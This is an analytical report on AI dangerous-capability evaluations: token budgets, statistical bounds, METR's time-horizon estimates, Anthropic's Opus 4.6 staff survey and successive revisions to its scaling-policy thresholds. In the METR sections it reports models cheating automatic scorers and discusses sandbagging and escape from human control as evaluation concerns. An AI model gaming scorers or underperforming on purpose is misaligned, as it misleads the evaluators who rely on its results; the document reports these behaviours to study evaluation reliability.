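The institute also had data from ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could do. At large budgets, newer models also tended to solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. If a developer tests every generation with the same small budget, its measured margin can look stable while the real margin shrinks.

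*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents solved more hacking exercises on a test called Cybench as their budgets rose, but barely improved on a test of defensive security work. To estimate results at smaller budgets without new runs, the study also took completed runs and counted only what the model had achieved before reaching a lower limit. Any developer with logs of its runs can use this method to see how quickly the score rose, but not what a larger budget would have added.

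### What it would take to overturn the invented verdict

These measurements help us judge the 18-point gap in the invented example. FrontierMath scores rose about 12 points with a tenfold increase in budget. Humanity's Last Exam scores also rose about 12 points, but with a 78-fold increase, or roughly 6 points per tenfold increase.

If the invented test behaved like FrontierMath, closing the gap would take 10^(18/12), or about 32, times the budget. If it behaved like Humanity's Last Exam, closing the gap would take 10^(18/6), or 1,000, times the budget. If each attempt in the developer's test cost $5, the break-even cost would be about $160 per attempt in the first case, which almost anyone could afford. In the second case it would be $5,000, which a well-funded team could afford but most novices could not.

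The gap may be partly due to chance. If the test had 100 independent tasks, a model that scored 42% could have a true success rate of about 50%, the upper 95% bound. Better elicitation would then need to add only 10 points to close the gap. On the steeper slope, that would take about seven times the budget, or about $34 per attempt.

I would not call this verdict robust for a threshold about well-funded teams. For a threshold about novices, whether it is robust depends on which slope is right. The developer could find the slope by running the test at two or three budgets. The calculation also assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate, but many curves eventually flatten. Measuring the score at the break-even budget is safer than extrapolating to it.

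### How much a run of failures rules out

Developers sometimes report that a model failed every task in a test, but this result isn't conclusive when there are few tasks. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability that it fails all of n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. The largest success rate that gives at least a 5% chance of this result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails every task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 14% for 20 tasks and about 5% for 60. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tasks, so a developer that wants to rule out a success rate above 1% needs about 300. These are upper limits, not estimates of the model's ability, because a model that can't do the tasks at all would also fail every one.

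A 14% success rate may be far too high if an attacker can try repeatedly, because ten independent attempts would give about a 78% chance of at least one success. At the 5% limit from 60 tasks, that chance would be about 39%.

Independence is often the weakest assumption in this calculation. Suppose the 20 tasks are really four versions each of five tasks, and a model that fails one version fails them all. The developer then has only five independent results, and the upper limit rises from 14% to 45%. Even with 20 independent tasks, the limit rises to about 22% if graders wrongly marked one success as a failure.

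### METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's tests of OpenAI's models illustrate these checks. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's success rate across those lengths.

METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, in which the model satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task properly. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

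METR judged that incremental development beyond GPT-5 could continue without serious risk from automated AI research or from models that spread and survive beyond human control. It defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later saw that this was circular, because nobody could tell whether the next model was a small enough improvement until they had measured it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, METR instead made a judgment about the next six months, assuming that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

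OpenAI judged that this model did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR tested it on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also investigated several ways the estimate could be too low. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. METR also found seven faulty or unclear tasks.

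| Treatment | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Leave out the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | |
| Count cheating runs as successes | About 3 h 48 min | Up to about 10 h |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min | 2 h to 17.4 h |

Rescoring about 4% of the runs moved the estimate by around 40%. Together, the two changes nearly doubled it. METR considered the cheating unambiguous and the disqualifications fair. It also looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which pushes the estimate up. The last row therefore shows how sensitive the estimate is to these changes, but it is not a better estimate.

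Changing other assumptions made less difference or lowered the horizon. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When METR replaced its usual setup with OpenAI's own Codex software, the horizon fell to less than an hour. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

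To estimate an upper limit on the time horizon over the next six months, METR repeatedly resampled its data and estimated the current horizon and growth rate each time. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Only 2.5% of the resulting projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, so METR used that as the limit. METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give a limit below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was below the level needed for the dangers it was considering.

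This ceiling also depends on the scoring. If it moved in proportion to the starting estimate, it would be about 17 hours without the faulty tasks and about 19 hours with cheating runs counted as successes. With both changes it would be about 26 hours, which is above METR's 20-hour bound. A ceiling above 20 hours would not by itself have meant the model was dangerous, because METR set the danger level higher than that. But METR gave no figure for that level, so an outsider can't calculate how much the assumptions would have to change to alter the verdict.

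### The ceiling and later measurements

OpenAI's measured models, both released in early 2026, stayed below half the ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR estimated about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the AI news site Aigazine, and about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, according to Smith at the site gentic.news.

This supports METR's method only modestly, because a ceiling designed to be exceeded in 2.5% of projections should hold almost every time. METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks in January, although its new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the earlier ranges. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. The ceiling also covered only OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February.

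The comparison gets worse if cheating counts as success. GPT-5.4's horizon then rises to about 13 hours, close to the ceiling. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported a very large effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 h | 3.8 h | 1.4 |
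| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | About 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | More than 270 h | More than 24 |

The 270-hour figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, since METR had no tasks nearly that long. It is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could do work that takes a person 270 hours. The true figure could still be higher than 11.3 hours, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. One way to find out is to fix the loophole and run the task again.

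### Measuring models near the end of the scale

The scoring rule matters more for strong models because they solve nearly all of METR's tasks, so a handful of hard ones determines their time horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The top of the range was about four times the bottom for Opus 4.5 and about twelve times for Opus 4.6.

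METR (2026) published an unusually open sensitivity analysis of its own time-horizon estimates in March 2026. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Using only tasks that METR had never made public cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

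In one test, METR replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and without them it could drop more steeply at the long end. An outsider who saw only the two horizons would conclude that the model had got worse.

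METR found that most reasonable analysis choices gave estimates within the existing 95% range, and it considered task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But it mostly changed one choice at a time. Multiplying the three reductions above would give an estimate of about 3 hours, below the bottom of the range. That is probably too low because the effects may overlap, but METR's separate checks don't show by how much.

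A margin that looks large in hours can be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that says its model is "ten times below" a time-horizon cut-off should also state the model's horizon.

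By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

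Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The mix of tasks is therefore an important assumption for a threshold about automating AI research. A reviewer who gives most weight to coding could reach a different verdict from the same results than one who gives most weight to choosing research directions.

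Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text show a break in the trend, while two broad indexes of ability do not. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, a reviewer would need to vary the computing budget to estimate the pace of progress as well as the level of ability.

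### What developers should publish

Outsiders can do most of this work if they have the result of every attempt. For each one, a developer should publish:

- the task's group, so that reviewers can tell which results are independent
- the tokens and money the model had used when it first succeeded
- whether the model refused
- the original score and any later correction, with the reason

The developer should also state its cut-off before testing, describe the tools and the human comparison group, and report at least one run that combines its strongest elicitation methods. I would add the break-even improvement and the developer's reasons for thinking a capable user couldn't achieve it. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend reporting ability across a range of computing budgets instead of just one.

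Because METR publishes its raw data and code, an independent analyst could redo part of its work. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how the analysis treats human completion times. Including people who had tried and failed raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so someone forecasting when a model will cross a threshold can put more trust in METR's growth rate than in its estimate for any one model.

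When biological tests must be kept secret, developers could replace each task with a code number and still publish the scores, budgets and corrections. If even that reveals too much, an outside reviewer could run the calculations privately and publish the break-even values.

### Why a wide range does not show a crossing

Suppose a model fails all three tasks in a test. The upper limit on its success rate is about 63%, above the hypothetical cut-off of 60%. A model from 2020 would get the same result and limit. The range is wide because the test has only three tasks. An upper limit above the cut-off is therefore not evidence either way about whether the model is dangerous.

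A range that includes the cut-off leaves open whether the threshold has been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's progress has accelerated by a factor of about 1.3 to 3, a range that includes the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. If only the top 5% of a range is above the cut-off, a crossing is possible but unlikely on that evidence, and the developer may have other evidence that makes it even less likely.

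A developer whose range includes the cut-off should have to either test further within a fixed time or apply the safeguards in the meantime. This is better than having reviewers treat every wide range as a crossing, which would give developers a reason to hide their uncertainty and publish only their central estimates. It is also better than attaching no consequences to a wide range, because developers could then avoid difficult verdicts by running weak tests. The break-even value helps the developer choose which test to run, because it identifies the assumption most likely to change the verdict.

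## Signs of optimistic bias in a developer's estimate

Optimistic bias is a tendency to place a model further below a threshold than the evidence supports. A developer can introduce it by choosing, from the defensible values for each assumption, the one that makes its model look less dangerous. Sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion could change under different assumptions, but not whether the developer chose its assumptions fairly. The bias doesn't require dishonesty, because people who want to release a model may stop checking once they get the answer they hoped for.

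An estimate can be too low for reasons other than bias. Suppose a developer's threshold is an acceleration factor of 2, meaning that AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to AI research. The developer publishes an estimate of 1.7, and the true figure turns out to be 2.2. If this was an honest error, the developer's other estimates should miss in both directions. A developer that was uncertain and said so would have published a range, perhaps 1.4 to 2.5, and readers would have known that the threshold might have been crossed. If the developer was biased, most of its estimates will miss in the same direction, and a reviewer who checks its working will probably find several choices that lowered the figure.

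Deliberate caution errs in the opposite direction from optimistic bias. Anthropic, for example, applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. A developer should keep such caution out of the estimate itself. If it believes the factor is 1.7 but publishes 2.1 to be safe, outsiders can't later tell how well it estimates. It can instead publish 1.7 and take the precautions that 2.1 would call for.

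### How small choices add up

Suppose a neutral analysis would give an acceleration factor of 2.2. The developer then makes five choices, such as using a slightly faster baseline or leaving out a test on which its newest model did unusually well. Each choice lowers the estimate by 5%:

2.2 × 0.95^5 ≈ 1.7

Few reviewers would object to a 5% difference in any one of these choices. But two such differences are enough to bring the estimate just under 2, and all five make it look comfortably low.

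The same result can happen by chance. If each choice were equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 5%, independently of the others, the estimate would end up below 2 whenever at least four of the five lowered it, which happens in 6 of 32 cases, or about 19% of the time. So an estimate that is too low is weak evidence of bias. A reviewer learns more by listing the choices, with the direction and size of each one's effect, and asking which alternatives the developer considered.

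The auditors' indicators of bias translate into similar checks.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A change of method or definition that favours the developer | The verdict under the old method | The old method had stopped working |
| Assumptions that all lean one way | The direction and size of every choice | Several choices depend on the same forecast |
| Extra scrutiny of unwelcome results | Whether the developer rechecked reassuring results too | The unwelcome results contained visible mistakes |
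| Results just inside a limit | When the developer set the limit, and how many results are close to it | The model's ability really is close to the limit |
| A summary more confident than the details | The raw results behind the summary | Someone shortened the text carelessly |

### How Anthropic ruled out its threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is a good case for these checks because the company published much of the detail. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but the model passed most of them. On one set of AI research tasks it scored 0.613, just over the 0.6 limit. In another test, it made code for AI chips run 427 times as fast with experimental scaffolding (the software that runs a model and gives it tools) and 190 times as fast with the standard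 version. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours.

Because the tests could no longer rule out the threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

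Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 of 16 in the model's system card, and wrote in its February Risk Report that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold.

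That summary was wrong about one person. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and had clearly been answering a different one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

The survey also couldn't show that the chance was small, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, all would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same 0 of 16. The company used this result to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

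### What the signs suggest about the survey

Anthropic changed its method just as the old one stopped producing reassuring results, though it had a good reason, since the old tests were no longer informative. It also changed who took the survey. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, while the new one deliberately included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by a median of 100%, less than in the earlier surveys.

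Anthropic explained that it widened the sample beyond heavy users because their work may be unusually easy to automate, whereas the threshold concerned entry-level research in general. It also acknowledged that people need experience with a model to judge it well. The wider sample seems reasonable, but it makes the result hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic could have solved this by reporting the heavy users' answers separately.

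The follow-ups are the clearest example of extra scrutiny for unwelcome results. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think a model meets a threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. Six people will then answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the developer contacts only those six, it will correct the three mistakes but report three yeses instead of four, because it will miss the person who meant yes but answered no. The error is small, but it always makes the model look less capable. Contacting everyone, or everyone whose answers seemed inconsistent, would avoid it.

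On a set of hard software problems, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of 45 on average, just under the limit of 22.5. This isn't suspicious, because the limit belonged to a lower checkpoint whose requirements Anthropic said it had already met. The score of 0.613 is more informative, because Anthropic published it even though it was barely over the company's own limit. A developer that wanted to hide a crossing might have found a reason to run that test again.

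Anthropic's summaries sounded more confident than the details. In the system card, it described a "gray zone" in which Opus 4.6's margin to the threshold of replacing an entry-level employee was unclear, and called its case for ruling the threshold out more tenuous than for any previous model. It also reported that some participants thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In the executive summary of the Risk Report, it described the model as "far from" fully automating research in key fields. These statements are consistent because fully automating research is a higher bar, but someone who read only the summary would not have learned how uncertain Anthropic was about the lower one.

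Together, the signs suggest that the survey was biased towards a low answer, but not that Anthropic tried to hide the problem. Anthropic published the first answers, with the 11–3–2 split, and prepared the sabotage report that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### METR's review

METR spent about seven weeks examining this part of the Risk Report and published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

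METR agreed mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. Some of this evidence didn't exist in February, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than it supports Anthropic's published argument.

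The reviewers rated the survey's coarse answer options as a significant issue, meaning one that adds real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion. They rated the framing as a minor issue. The survey had "ASL 4" in its title and was introduced to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees who read this knew which answer the company expected, and probably knew that the other answer would be expensive.

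METR also considered the small sample and the selective follow-ups minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its original review, METR rated the miscounted answer as a significant issue, but it removed this criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

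One of METR's criticisms would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic's conclusion covered automated research in any field, including weapons and energy, but its evidence came from AI research. The company called AI research its "early proxy" because it understood that field best. The proxy works if AI research is automated before the other dangerous fields. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted Anthropic to make the argument explicitly, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. Without such a comparison, Anthropic could miss a model that reached a dangerous level in a narrower field while still failing as an AI researcher.

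METR also objected that Anthropic had tested only for full automation. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research directions. If choosing directions took a fifth of the staff's time and AI did everything else instantly, the same staff could direct up to five times as many projects. A shortage of computing power would reduce the gain, but progress could still become dangerously fast. Whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job is a poor test of that risk, because a model could fail at part of the job, such as setting priorities, and still greatly speed up research.

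METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a field where people could enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long each participant had used the model. It suggested tracking how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on AI research, to give earlier warning. All of these changes would take little effort, and most would make the next survey more useful whatever the results.

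### How well people judge their own speed-up

METR doubted the survey partly because of its own earlier trial. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and gave them 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, it decided at random whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

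This result describes the tools of early 2025 and is a poor basis for estimating what current models do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that later models do materially speed developers up. Some developers declined to take part in the follow-up study, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to make that work much faster, so the study probably understated the speedup. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output well. METR now considers this method unreliable and has been exploring others.

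The trial's finding about people's beliefs is still useful. Even after doing the work, the developers wrongly believed that AI had helped them. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated the AI, they would have exaggerated what Opus 4.6 could do, and the survey would have leaned towards finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust such surveys in general, but it isn't evidence that this one was too optimistic about safety.

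Staff could also err in the other direction. The survey asked what the model could do after three months of better scaffolding. Few people would have tried this, and METR was especially doubtful that staff could judge it. In the chip-code test, new scaffolding raised the result from 190-fold to 427-fold.

### Changes in the wording of thresholds

A developer can also make a crossing less likely by changing the threshold. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models could cross AI R&D-4 in the near future. Later that month, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced that threshold with one that required AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It has since revised its numerical test for the new threshold at least twice.

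| Version | In force from | When AI progress has accelerated enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such help |

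Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) used a fixed period in the past as its baseline for progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it with an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI's help. If growing computing budgets would have sped up progress anyway, this change raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.1 also added that models cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

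Anthropic said the April change clarified the threshold without significantly altering its substance. Some readers had thought the threshold might mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company explained that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The median participant in the Opus 4.6 survey already reported a productivity gain of 100%, so if the threshold had referred to productivity, the company's own staff might have put that model at the threshold. Anthropic's interpretation is still more natural, because version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress and did not mention productivity.

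The later change is harder to call a clarification, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be double both baselines, which can make a threshold harder to cross but never easier. Suppose a company's models would improve by 10 points a year without AI's help, their fastest sustained rate without it was 13 points, and they now improve by 22. Progress is 2.2 times the first baseline, which meets that part of the April test. It is only 1.7 times the second, so it fails the July test, and this one change of definition has the same effect as the five small choices in the earlier example.

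The change has a reasonable technical justification. Nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI, whereas a company can measure its own past progress, and a second baseline makes it less likely that one poor guess will trigger the threshold. But Anthropic also tightened a condition about the future. In April, the trend only had to be one that "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but by July it had to seem "likely to lead" to it. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach. The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret the company's August 2026 statement that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2".

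In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3, lowering the scale of harm required but raising the level of help required. It said it wanted the wording to track the danger better. The old wording covered any model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing, even if the model couldn't replace scarce specialists. Under that wording, Anthropic's June verdict on Claude Mythos 5 would have been much harder to defend, unless it could show that the model's help didn't extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

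OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. Under its 2023 framework, one way a model could be rated Critical was by conducting AI research fully autonomously. The example was a model that found and validated a method for doubling computing efficiency by itself. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that made one such discovery could have met the old threshold but not the new one. OpenAI said it meant the revised framework to focus on severe risks it could measure. In one respect, its wording is harder to adjust later than Anthropic's, because it uses the pace of progress in 2024 as a fixed baseline.

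### Critics' reading and Anthropic's reasons

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog, thezvi, thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6. But in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he objected that the company had ruled out the threshold by asking its employees after the formal tests had failed. In the next part of his review, he described Anthropic's process as "breaking down" and doubted that it would reliably reach the right answer for a stronger model, though he thought every other developer's system was worse. Later that month, he wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

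Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a different explanation, speaking for himself rather than the company. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before the awkward results for Opus 4.6, because he thought the old policy had design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching its higher thresholds within two years, but he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would do the public little good while competitors carried on.

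By his account, this put Anthropic under enormous pressure to find in its risk assessments that models were below the thresholds. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he argued that it could be more honest about risk if an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered consequences it considered unreasonable.

This is unusually direct evidence of an incentive to underestimate danger, since it comes from someone who advised on the assessments. It also supports part of the critics' case, because a process under that much pressure needs more outside checking than a survey of employees provides. Karnofsky acknowledges that his solution, flexible rules, leaves more room for motivated reasoning. A company with no fixed consequences has less reason to distort its verdict, but it can more easily decide afterwards that an honest verdict requires little action.

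The rest of version 3.0 makes the change look less convenient for Anthropic than the dates suggest. Under the old policy, crossing AI R&D-4 mainly required Anthropic to argue that its models would not cause serious harm by pursuing goals of their own. The new policy requires a similar argument at a separate threshold for sabotage, and Anthropic immediately declared that some of its models had reached that threshold. It therefore kept the most important duty attached to the threshold it removed, but not the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund note that the company now says missing its published safety goals would "reflect poorly" on it, which is a much weaker penalty.

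### The incentive to overstate a model's ability

Developers also have reasons to make their models look more capable than they are. Customers and investors like powerful models, and a warning that a model is almost too dangerous to release can work as advertising. A company that wants strict regulation might also exaggerate a danger, either from real concern or because its smaller competitors would struggle to comply. People who have spent months building a model may be too impressed by it.

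A reviewer shouldn't assume which way a developer leans, because incentives to overstate and to understate a model's abilities can operate in the same company at the same time. Its marketing staff may describe the model as a tireless engineer while its risk report stresses that the model loses track of long projects. The reviewer can compare both descriptions with the same test results and ask the developer to explain any difference. Sometimes there is a good explanation, since a model that sometimes completes a week of work in a day, with help, can be very valuable to a customer and still be unable to replace an employee.

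A developer is probably under more pressure to stay below the threshold if declaring a crossing would delay a release or force it to restrict the product. But if a declaration would bring publicity and require only safeguards the developer has already built, the stronger pressure could easily be to declare a crossing.

### Correcting for a known lean

Other fields correct for optimism without proving that any particular planner is biased. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with a figure drawn from similar past cases and uses the details of the current case only to adjust it. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, applied it to construction. In 2004, planners of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh had a base cost estimate of £255 million. Based on past rail projects, an 80% chance of staying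 within budget required adding 57%, which raised the figure to £400 million.

The UK Treasury has standard corrections of this kind, called optimism-bias uplifts, which draw on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of 50 large public projects. The upper uplift for construction costs is 24% for standard buildings and 200% for projects that develop new equipment. Planners normally start from the upper figure and must justify any reduction by showing that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

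A reviewer could treat threshold forecasts the same way. Suppose a developer has made eight dated forecasts of when its models would reach particular test scores. Dividing the actual time by the forecast time gives these ratios:

0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2

In the eight earlier cases, the median ratio of actual to forecast time was 0.75. If the developer now expects to reach a threshold in 12 months, the corrected forecast is 9 months. For planning safeguards, the reviewer might use a ratio of 0.6 instead, which gives about 7 months. Safeguards scheduled that way would have been ready in time in seven of the eight cases.

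The developer could then earn a smaller correction, as planners do under the Treasury's system. To do so, it might ask an outsider to write its staff survey, keep the threshold's wording fixed for a year, or recheck reassuring results as carefully as alarming ones.

The correction's weak point is its reference class, because AI developers have made very few dated forecasts about thresholds, whereas construction planners have hundreds of finished railways and roads to compare with. Forecasts of test scores are more plentiful but may go wrong in different ways. A developer that knows about the correction could also pad its forecasts to cancel it out. If the developer has been overstating its models' abilities, a standard correction for optimism would make its estimates worse. Until a developer has a record like the invented one above, a reviewer should publish any corrected estimate separately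 from the developer's own figure, so that readers can later check which was closer.

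## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026: an estimate checked from outside

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends largely on one number, the acceleration factor, so outsiders can check it more directly than a threshold about weapons. In the autumn of 2026, METR calculated the factor from Anthropic's own figures and made a separate estimate with much wider access to the company's data. Both results were just under 2, the level at which the threshold applies. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, although in a system card dated one day earlier it had judged that its newest model did not meet it.

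### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.

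A doubling counts only if it is "plausible" that much of it comes from automated research or engineering rather than from more staff or computing power. It must also seem likely that the acceleration would become even greater if the trend continued.

The words "expect" and "plausible" allow Anthropic to act before the doubling appears in its data, and without proving that AI caused it. But the policy doesn't specify how soon the expected doubling must come, or how sure Anthropic must be. Anthropic would comply whether it declared the threshold met at a 60% chance of a doubling within a year or waited until it was nearly certain.

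Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling that pace means making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If training compute still triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

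Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to

√(research labour × experiment computing power)

With the same computing power, the labour needed rises with the square of the pace of progress. Cotra thought algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she thought that after several months it might take about ten times the labour.

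Anthropic's staff report gains of about this size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its 2025 trial, software developers had believed AI sped them up when it had slowed them down.

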